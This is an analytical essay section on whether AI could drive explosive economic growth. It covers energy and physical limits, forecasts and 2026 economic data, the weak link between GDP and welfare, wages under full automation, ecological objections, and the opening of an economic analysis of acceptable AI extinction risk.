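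That ceiling could be extremely high. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the space within reach over 100,000 years could store up to 10¹³⁴ bits, which would allow 2 to the power of 10¹³⁴ arrangements. If value could rise by one unit for each arrangement, 2% growth could last for more than 10¹³⁵ years. So a finite number of arrangements doesn't rule out growth for millennia. Their conclusion that long-run growth can be at most cubic also depends on the assumption that a kilogram of matter can hold only a limited amount of value. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on the far future of civilisations, discusses whether physics sets such a limit but leaves the question open. Karnofsky's thought experiment makes a limit seem likely, but it relies on intuition about what people could value.

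Appeals to knowledge don't remove these limits either. The economist Julian Simon called people "the ultimate resource" because they have ideas, and Andreessen agrees. But people also need matter and energy. Abbot and Malani calculate that at 1% growth a year, the human population would weigh as much as the Earth in about 3,000 years. The physicist David Deutsch argues that, with the right knowledge, people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, but those laws still impose limits, such as the speed of light. New physics might loosen the limits, though Sandberg and Manheim note that past discoveries have more often tightened them.

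### Faster growth and nearer ceilings

Even an enormous stock runs out surprisingly soon if its use grows exponentially. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, to supply the world at today's rate of energy use for about 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 3% a year, the same supply would last about 680 years.

Doubling the growth rate roughly halves the time it takes to reach a ceiling. The table applies Murphy's formula to today's energy use. The first two limits assume that people use the energy on Earth and that it doesn't come from sunlight falling there.

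| Annual growth in energy use | 1,000 times today's use (possible runaway greenhouse) | 15,000 times today's use (boiling) | The Sun's entire output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 years | 960 years | 3,100 years |
| 2.3% | 300 years | 420 years | 1,300 years |
| 15% | 49 years | 69 years | 220 years |
| 30% | 26 years | 37 years | 120 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could bring the boiling point within a single lifetime, because its electricity use has recently grown by about 15% a year. But their calculation applies that rate to all energy use from the start, and by their own figures AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15% annual growth, AI's own consumption would take about 110 years to reach the same point. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from the move into space that he and Nachtrieb call the obvious next step.

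The 30% row matters most for explosive growth. If energy use rose in step with output, waste heat could stop such growth on Earth within a few decades. Twenty years at 30% would multiply energy use by 190 and warm the surface by nearly 2 °C on Murphy's formula. The actual warming could be two or three times as great, because a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Better efficiency or a move into space would postpone the problem. Even without either, the economy would become many times larger before waste heat stopped its growth.

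This is why Karnofsky can use the atoms argument to support the possibility of explosive growth, while Naudé uses Murphy's calculation against growth economics. Karnofsky reasons that if 2% growth can't last for ten thousand years, the present is an unusual period, which could end in stagnation, collapse or a burst of much faster growth that reaches the limits sooner. He estimates that output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years.

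A smaller acceleration would stay far below these limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the last century's progress had happened at that pace, people would have landed on the Moon in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. If energy use also grew by a century's worth in a decade, it would rise about tenfold, and by Murphy's formula the waste heat would warm the Earth by about a tenth of a degree.

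## Forecasts and economic data up to late 2026

If AI were packing a century of technological progress into a decade, it would show up in the national accounts, and so far it hasn't. The American economy grew by about 2.3% in the year to September 2026, close to its usual rate. Published growth forecasts for the coming years range from 2% a year to more than 30%, largely because forecasters answer different questions. Some say what they expect, and others say what would happen if AI became extremely capable and firms adopted it quickly.

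### The optimists' numbers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest figure in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more once AI could automate all human work. He thought AI might match human AI researchers by about 2027, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't contradict him. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described 20% annual growth in developing countries as a dream scenario.

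Elon Musk expects growth of 15% a year once humanoid robots enter mass production, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality*. He also thinks AI will probably enlarge the world economy by up to 30%. This is a much smaller claim than Aschenbrenner's 30% a year, since a total increase of 30% over ten years would mean annual growth of only 2.7%.

None of these statements comes with a probability, and all of them depend on machines that don't exist yet. They are hard to test until somebody specifies how much growth to expect from a given amount of AI and a given level of adoption.

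### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September, works out what the American economy would look like at the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions.

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. AI can affect only the tasks of cognitive occupations, such as management, sales, programming and office work, which employ 62% of workers. To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity (TFP) by

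0.6 × m × d × a.

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of all paid work that AI can affect, d is the share of that work people actually do with AI, and a is the productivity gain on each task, expressed as a logarithm. In the middle scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
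| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
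| Average growth, 2025–29 | about 2.3% | about 3.6% | about 7.9% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's GDP index and makes the scenarios easier to compare with other forecasts, which usually give averages over several years. The modest scenario is slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial one is in line with 2023 forecasts by banks and consultants. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs estimate from that year of 1.5 extra percentage points of annual growth. Even the extreme scenario reaches only half the 30% that defines explosive growth.

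### What produces the $44 trillion

In the extreme scenario, which uses the highest value of every input, AI can affect half of all work, firms use it for most of that work, and it more than doubles productivity wherever they use it. Korinek and colleagues chose these values and didn't derive them from a theory of AI progress. They say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

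TFP rises by only 13% in this scenario, much less than GDP. Most of the remaining gain comes from capital. When AI takes over a task completely, firms want many more computers to do the work people used to do. The model assumes investors respond strongly to higher returns, and by 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times annual output, so 56% more capital comes to roughly $66 trillion. Nearly all of it would have to be invested between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, at about $19 trillion a year, which is more than half of current American GDP. Falling chip prices would reduce the bill, and foreigners could pay part of it, but it is still very hard to see how anyone could build so much so quickly. If investors respond only a third as strongly as the model assumes, GDP rises by 21% instead of 32%, reaching about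 $41 trillion, but this still requires nearly $40 trillion of extra capital.

Other simplifications make the model's growth estimates too low. It has no advanced robots, although Musk's forecast depends on them. It also leaves out most of the feedback between AI and research that could make growth accelerate. Research's share of GDP rises only along a slow trend, so a third more output pays for about a third more research. As a result, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer agreed, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

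In October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank that one internal model "suggests" US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spreads quickly. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that he accepted this sounded far-fetched but said it followed from AI continuing to improve. In the model, though, better AI has little effect unless firms also adopt it and investors pay for the computers. If firms used the extreme scenario's AI for 20% of the work it could affect instead of 60%, the gain in total factor productivity would fall from 13% to about 5%.

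### Official projections and the Karger survey

Most official forecasters expect hardly any acceleration. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects nine projections of average American growth for 2025–29 from government agencies, international bodies and private firms. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. Two projections for the late 2040s are lower, at 1.3% and 1.6%, largely because the workforce is ageing.

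Karger and colleagues then ran their own survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the specialists and economists earned $100 an hour. Even so, only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who didn't. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for this, which made little difference.

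Respondents first forecast growth given everything they believed about AI and the economy. They then repeated the forecast for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- With moderate progress, AI can do nearly all five-day software jobs, and robot taxis can drive wherever people can.
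- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay the use of AI. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth.

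| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Every group expected growth below 4% for the rest of this decade even with rapid AI progress, about the same as in Anthropic's substantial scenario. For the late 2040s, only the economists still expected growth below 4%. Their range was wide, and the median of their 90th-percentile forecasts was 7%. Some AI specialists forecast growth far above 10%.

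*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports the economists' reasons, which include the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity, the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, and the ageing population. Several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

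The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. That probably looks too low after the progress of 2026, including the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic. But raising it would hardly affect their growth forecasts. An economist who became certain of rapid progress and accepted the median forecast for that scenario would raise their growth forecast from 2.5% to 3.3%. Disagreement over capabilities explained only 5.2% of the variation in this survey, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), and most of the rest came from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

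The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s is surprisingly low. Suppose AI took over nine-tenths of all work for free over twenty years and everyone it displaced stayed idle. The weak-link formula would then give growth of about 5% a year with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, and about 12% with the 0.5 that Anthropic's model uses. The lower forecast therefore implies that people keep doing a lot of work that AI could do, or that the surge is over by 2045. Both are possible, but the survey's rapid-progress scenario includes robots that work as cheaply as people, which removes many of the usual obstacles.

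Growth forecasts also seem to depend on how the question is asked. For the Anthropic paper, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran each person's answers through their model, and the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. Karger's sample of the public, asked directly about growth, predicted a five-year average of 2.4%. The surveys used different people at different times, but many Americans seem to hold views about AI that imply faster growth than they would predict if asked directly. Either they haven't thought through the consequences, or they sense obstacles that the model leaves out.

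Opinion may not have moved much since. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a newer Forecasting Research Institute finding that roughly four-fifths of each group expected little change by the end of 2030.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The latest quarter looks good for the optimists. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September 2026. The economy grew by 1.1% in those three months, which would amount to 4.3% if the pace lasted a whole year.

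Single quarters vary too much to show a trend. US growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) gives 2.5% and 2.2% for the first two quarters of 2026. Growth over the four quarters ending in mid-2026 was about 2.3%.

Statisticians also revise these figures heavily. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3%. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the increase came largely from new estimates of software prices, and another revision is due on 23 December. The 0.9-point revision is more than twice the 0.4 points that AI adds to annual growth by 2030 in Anthropic's modest scenario.

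Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of AI's possible effect because it doesn't rise just because more people are working. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports that it grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts growth since late 2019 at 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Both figures predate the latest GDP revision, so the next estimate will probably be somewhat higher.

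That is a real improvement, but the earlier period includes the 2008 financial crisis and the later one includes the pandemic, so the comparison can't show how much AI contributed. Productivity also rises when firms work their staff and machines harder, as they tend to in a boom. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series that is meant to remove this effect. A lasting rise in that series would be much stronger evidence that AI is raising productivity than one quarter of strong growth in output per hour, although the series is also erratic from quarter to quarter.

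### Building AI and using it

AI can currently raise GDP in two ways. Companies can build data centres, which counts as investment even if the centres never make a profit. People can also use AI to produce more, which is the effect the growth forecasts are about.

US business investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and investment in software rose by 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects AI investment in the United States to reach 1.9% of GDP, according to Putzier's *US-Konjunktur bleibt in Schwung* (2026).

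AI investment adds less to growth than you would expect from these numbers, because much of the money goes on imported chips and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If AI investment rose from 1.3% to 1.9% of GDP in a year and half of the extra spending went abroad, it would add about 0.3 points to growth. Spending the same amount on data centres every year after that would add nothing further to growth by itself. Consumer spending contributed the most to growth in the second quarter, at 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 for investment of all kinds.

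The accounts don't show the gain from using AI separately, but Korinek and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work, a figure they call conservative, and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. A gain of 35% to 57% on each task would mean that AI has so far raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4% in total. The St. Louis Fed estimates that people used generative AI in just under 6% of working hours, and with that figure the same formula gives a gain of 1% to 1.6%. Spread over three or four years, even this higher estimate is at most about half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among pandemic effects, tariffs and an energy shock.

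### Interest rates and share prices

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be more considered than survey answers. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. The textbook formula is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their own consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 15% raises the interest rate by 13 points. Even a one-in-ten chance of such growth should raise it by a little over one point.

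Korinek and colleagues leave this link out of their model. In the extreme scenario, the return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, and they say including the link could raise the return substantially. Higher borrowing costs would make the $66 trillion of extra capital even harder to finance.

Interest rates have not risen by anything like 13 points. According to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026), the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, in response to inflation of well over 3%. So investors don't seem to be counting on 15% growth within a few years. The economist Basil Halperin and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that low interest rates also count against an imminent catastrophe, because people who expected to die soon would have little reason to save. The absence of very high rates is therefore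 some evidence against both explosive growth and catastrophe, though it is only as good as investors' judgement. If investors saw a smaller chance of explosive growth, or expected it further in the future, the effect on rates would be hard to tell apart from the effects of inflation and government borrowing.

Share prices are weaker evidence about growth, even though Putzier describes the stock market as booming. In the simplest model, a share is worth its annual dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends. A $1 dividend growing at 2% is worth $25 if investors require a 6% return. If growth rises to 10% and the required return to 14%, it is still worth $25, so faster growth throughout the economy needn't raise share prices. An AI company's shares can also rise sharply because investors expect it to take business from other firms, which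 would make its owners rich without making the economy grow faster.

### What to look for by 2028 and 2030

Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Adoption should separate the scenarios earliest. His paper assumes that at the start of 2028 AI does about 2% of all work in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% or 8% in the extreme one. TFP in the first two scenarios then differs by only about half a per cent, which ordinary revisions could hide.

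The three scenarios were built to be identical in mid-2026, and nearly all the divergence comes after 2027. Ordinary growth today therefore fits all three equally well. But it does count against predictions of a boom by now, and against the GATE model's standard run, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027.

By 2030 the growth figures should be informative. A single year of 5% growth wouldn't prove much, especially after a recession, because growth reached 4.7% in the fastest year of the 1990s internet boom. Two or three such years would favour the optimists if adjusted TFP also grew by more than 2% a year and the growth didn't come only from data centre construction. Average growth above 5.5% for 2025–29 would exceed the economists' 90th percentile even for rapid AI progress. Even reaching their median for that case, 3.3%, would require average growth of about 4% in 2027–29 if growth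 in 2025 and 2026 averages 2.3%.

The best evidence for the cautious side would be slow growth despite heavy use of AI. If AI were doing 12% of all work in 2030, as in the substantial scenario, and growth were still around 2.5%, either the gains on each task would be smaller than the optimists think, or weak links would be limiting their effect on total output. Slow growth with little adoption would be much weaker evidence. It would refute forecasts of a boom by 2030, but it could equally be the early stage of a slow spread like electricity's, with most of the growth still to come.

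## Whether faster GDP growth would make people better off

Growth of 5% or 15% a year is worth having only if it improves people's lives. Andreessen's Manifesto assumes that it does, and states the fourth premise in very strong terms: "everything good is downstream of growth".

A lot of evidence supports the view that faster GDP growth would make people better off. People in rich countries live much longer than people in poor ones, and life expectancy worldwide has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to more than 70. Even Naudé, who calls infinite growth a fairy tale, grants that growth since the Industrial Revolution has come with better health, longer lives and less violence. The reason, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, is that food, housing and health care all cost money.

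But income only makes people better off if there are things worth buying. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) mentions the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836. Antibiotics that are cheap today would probably have saved him.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) accepts that people in high-GDP countries and decades are usually better off, but he denies that this helps anyone choose between possible futures. Given two possible futures for 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one in which GDP has grown more slowly.

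### How real GDP combines different goods

Real GDP has to put haircuts, steel and songs into one number. Leaving aside saving, government and trade, statisticians do this by weighting the growth in each good's quantity by its share of spending:

real GDP growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

where s₁ is the first good's share of spending and g₁ is the growth in its quantity. If restaurant meals make up 20% of spending and people eat 1% more of them, real GDP rises by 0.2%. Prices enter through the shares. Someone who buys meals at $20 and books at $10 presumably values one more meal about twice as much as one more book.

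The method works perfectly if everyone has the same tastes and, at given prices, rich and poor people buy goods in the same proportions. Economists call the second condition homothetic preferences. Someone with such preferences who prefers one basket of goods to another still prefers it when both baskets are a thousand times as big. When both conditions hold, higher real GDP always means that people are better off, regardless of which goods improved first.

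Nobody's tastes are like this. Elon Musk, for example, spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. When spending patterns change with income, real GDP depends on the path an economy took as well as on what it now produces.

### More goods and slower growth

Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it each year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food or music in a day, so as food becomes plentiful, a growing share of their spending goes to quartets, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

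Real GDP growth is 3% when quartets reach half of spending and 1.4% when they reach 90%, and it eventually approaches 1%. If growth averages 3% over fifty years, real GDP rises 4.4-fold, compared with 11.5-fold without music. People have 11.5 times as much food in both cases, and in the slower-growing economy they also have music.

If the quartets then disappear, real GDP falls further. The economy now produces what it would have produced if nobody had invented them, but its measured GDP is lower.

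In a longer version, food grows by 5% a year, quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. If people invent n goods, long-run growth is 5/n%. A world with five goods therefore grows by only 1% a year, but it is better to live in than a world with one good that grows by 5%. The familiar correlations still hold within each world. Richer countries can afford more of whatever exists, and later centuries have both more GDP and more kinds of goods. The correlation reverses only when someone compares possible futures.

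The example looks contrived, since many new goods, such as computer chips, have improved much faster than old ones. Trammell admits this but argues that variety might still slow measured growth, because researchers have to divide their effort among more products and producers may find it harder to expand output of something barely past the prototype stage. He doesn't estimate how often this happens, and his belief that GDP and prosperity are only weakly related across possible futures is a judgement. The example refutes "everything good is downstream of growth" as a rule for choosing between technologies, but it doesn't show that faster growth is usually bad.

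This is also a problem for the Manifesto, because Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices and wants as many prices as possible to reach zero. A free good has no share of spending, so further increases in its quantity add nothing to real GDP. In one of Trammell's models, goods become free and unlimited one after another while GDP growth stays constant. AI could therefore bring much of the abundance Andreessen wants without the explosive growth that other optimists forecast.

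GDP growth could also speed up while people became worse off. Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, perhaps natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds back GDP growth before it has risen more than tenfold. If beaches were the bottleneck, a government could remove them from the GDP figures by banning beach rentals. Real GDP growth would then take off, even though the ban had made people worse off.

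Trammell and Jones propose a more direct measure of welfare, based on what people will pay to avoid dying. If each of 10,000 workers wants $1,370 to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the group is accepting $13.7 million for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It rises when life gets better, but also when people get richer and care less about each dollar, so the measure has to separate the two:

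growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

where ρ is people's impatience and i is the interest rate. The last two terms estimate how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people. For the United States between 1940 and 2024, slides for the paper give 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3% a year, which multiplies lifetime utility nearly sevenfold. A conventional calculation from consumption gives roughly a doubling.

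That number would be excellent news for growth optimists, but it isn't reliable. According to Trammell and Jones, if the right interest rate is 4 points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even their preferred figures imply a fall of about a fifth since 1980, which is hard to reconcile with longer lives and better medicine. The method can't yet measure how much better off growth has made people, though it may eventually replace GDP for this purpose.

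### Wages when machines can do everything

Growth in the average also doesn't show who gets the money. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. If labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, the average wage would double if output per worker rose 20-fold, but halve if it rose only fivefold.

So far, pay has risen while labour's share has fallen. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that labour's share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Autor and Kausik estimate that the declining share accounted for 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced it raised output by more. They expect a further fall to raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. This assumes competitive markets. If companies used market power to take a bigger share, wages would fall.

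These estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that AI raises wages while lowering labour's share of income, but wages fall if AI can replace people too easily. The paper finds that existing estimates of how replaceable people are fall below the threshold at which this happens, but full automation would exceed it.

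For the fully automated case, Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If a country takes in people with the same skills as its residents, wages return to their old level once businesses have built enough extra equipment. If the newcomers have different skills, the two groups can gain from trade, and residents' total wages rise, although residents who compete most closely with the newcomers may lose.

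The table gives their long-run results when technological progress improves only the machines. Labour's share falls towards zero in every row.

| How well machines replace people | Are natural resources scarce? | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Well, but not perfectly | No | Rise rapidly |
| Perfectly | No | Stagnate |
| Well, but not perfectly | Yes | May rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Yes | Fall towards zero |

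As the workforce grows, each worker, human or robot, has less land to work with, which lowers wages. The effect could be slow. If 5% of income goes to landowners and robots are perfect substitutes for people, each tenfold increase in the combined workforce and its equipment lowers wages by about 11%, and a millionfold increase halves them. But landowners' share might not stay at 5% if a million times as many workers were competing for land.

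Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, if investors stop buying tools for people. A haulage firm can spend its money on lorries for human drivers or on driverless ones. As driverless lorries improve, the firm spends more of its money on them, and its remaining drivers have less equipment. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the owners of equipment, wages fall unless the technology that makes people more productive improves more than half as fast as the robots. If robots improve by 10% a year, that technology has to improve by more than 5% a year.

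### What comparative advantage guarantees

Andreessen thinks these worries rest on bad economics. The Manifesto says comparative advantage guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology", and that technology raises wages because employers pay workers according to their marginal productivity.

Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that people will still have some work. Suppose a robot can write ten reports or cook twenty meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. The robot is better at both, but it gives up half a report for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. Output is therefore highest if the person cooks and the robot writes.

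Comparative advantage doesn't determine the person's pay. If robots are scarce and an hour of robot time costs $100, a robot-cooked meal costs $5 in labour, and a person who cooks ten meals an hour can earn up to $50. If robot time costs $1 an hour, the same person can earn at most 50 cents, even though the comparative advantage is identical.

A cook who earns fifty cents an hour isn't necessarily poor, because cooking has become cheap too, and the wage still pays for the cooking of ten meals. But it may not cover the ingredients, which need land. This is the central argument of Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can replace people in every job. If landowners can earn more by using their land for machines than for crops, food becomes expensive while labour stays cheap. In an economy of humans, wages can't stay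 below subsistence, because people who can't afford food die and workers become scarce again. Machines remove this floor because they can keep working at wages on which a person would starve.

The essay puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, and the 20-year figure allows for the possibility that faster invention will keep wages up for some time. Wages could still crash in the short run if companies can add AI workers much faster than they can build the railways and factories those workers need.

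Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about the level of pay. In his model, AI eventually does some of every kind of work that growth depends on. If any of that work were left to people alone, the economy would soon run short of what they made, because their numbers stay fixed while everything else expands. A person's wage then equals the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. On average that wage is higher than before AGI, but it stops rising with output, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers. The model avoids Epoch AI's result mainly because it has no land or other resource in fixed supply.

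In his second argument, Andreessen confuses two kinds of productivity. A worker's marginal product is the extra output from employing one more person, and it can stay the same while output per worker rises sharply. If a factory's robots make 9,000 chairs a day and its 100 workers make 10 each, output is 100 chairs per worker, but hiring another worker still adds only 10.

Wages have risen along with technology for three centuries. Trammell and Korinek explain that when machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, where the extra output from machines makes their work more valuable. But they also describe a model in which wages rise at first and then fall as automation continues until no tasks are left for people. The historical record is therefore good evidence about the effects of partial automation, but not about what follows it.

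Wages could still be high after full automation if AI time stays scarce, if customers want human carers and performers, or if laws reserve some jobs for people. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, explains that comparative advantage makes good jobs possible but doesn't guarantee them, though many readers took the post as a promise.

People could also prosper without wages. After twenty years of 30% growth, 1% of output, divided equally among an unchanged population, would give each person almost twice today's average income. So a tiny tax could prevent poverty, if the people who owned the machines allowed it. Autor and Kausik point to countries rich in minerals, where a monarch or a few oligarchs often control the income, and to Norway, which invests its oil money in a public fund. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare state,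 but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". If wages collapsed, he would need some other way to get money to people who own nothing.

### The ecological objection

Growth can also make people worse off by damaging the natural world. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that humanity has already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which are limits on pressures such as climate change and nutrient pollution. They expect explosive growth to make this far worse, even if AI makes production cleaner. When a factory becomes more efficient, its products get cheaper and people buy more of them, which economists call the rebound effect.

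To keep pollution constant while output grows by 3% a year, producers have to cut pollution per unit of output by about 3% a year. If output grows by 30% a year, they have to cut it by 23% a year, and by more if pollution is already too high.

Growth optimists answer that technology can limit the environmental damage from growth. Andreessen proposes a huge expansion of nuclear power and notes that American carbon emissions per head are lower than a century ago. That is encouraging, but the climate responds to total emissions, and the American population has roughly tripled since then. He also blames technological stagnation for environmental ruin, citing the Aral Sea in the former Soviet Union. But Soviet planners drained the sea to grow more cotton, so the damage came from trying to raise output.

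Mainstream economists have a better version of the reply, in which carbon taxes and research subsidies steer invention towards clean technology. Naudé repeats his complaint about easy substitution, and also objects that this "directed technical change" concentrates on carbon and neglects the loss of species and habitats. The second objection is stronger, because nobody has a substitute for a rainforest, whereas nuclear power replaces coal quite well. Physical limits on energy use matter too, but much of the damage to species and habitats could come long before an economy reached them.

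O'Neill and colleagues would give up GDP growth as a goal in rich countries. They propose "satisficing", or meeting several needs well enough without maximising any of them. Their guide is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with a minimum standard of living as its inner ring and planetary boundaries as its outer one. To stay between the rings, they suggest taxes on environmental damage and caps on resource use, including limits on computing or on data centres' energy use. They also want governments to treat AI as a global commons, turn the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, and favour tools that people control over AI agents that act autonomously.

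They prefer guaranteed jobs for displaced workers, in fields such as care and environmental restoration, because an income alone may leave people without a purpose. Their comparison of 417 occupations gives some reason for concern. In estimates from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying, but that pattern weakens or even reverses in estimates from 2023, which take account of language models.

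One argument against growth is that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. Trammell and Jones similarly assume that getting more of the same goods, such as apples, eventually does little for people, but they think new and better goods can still bring large gains.

O'Neill and colleagues also claim that developing AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue growth at humanity's expense. They don't show how the AGI would acquire that goal from the economy. Companies seeking profit may well cut corners on safety, but that is different from training a model to maximise GDP.

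The resource caps don't depend on that claim, and they deal directly with the rebound effect, because a limit on total emissions holds however cheap production becomes. People can also support a cap without opposing growth. The economy can keep growing under a cap if the optimists are right about clean technology. Otherwise growth slows, but the environment is still protected.

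## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

The fifth premise of the accelerationist case is that AI's gains outweigh its dangers. The gravest danger is that advanced AI could kill everyone. Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate what chance of extinction would be worth accepting, and their answers range from almost none to 97%. The arithmetic is fairly simple, and the answers differ mostly because of different assumptions about what people stand to gain and whose lives count.

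### Jones's dilemma

Charles Jones, whose weak-link models predict slow growth for decades, considers the possibility of fast growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). He imagines an AI that society can run for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger come at once, and that survivors keep their higher income permanently.

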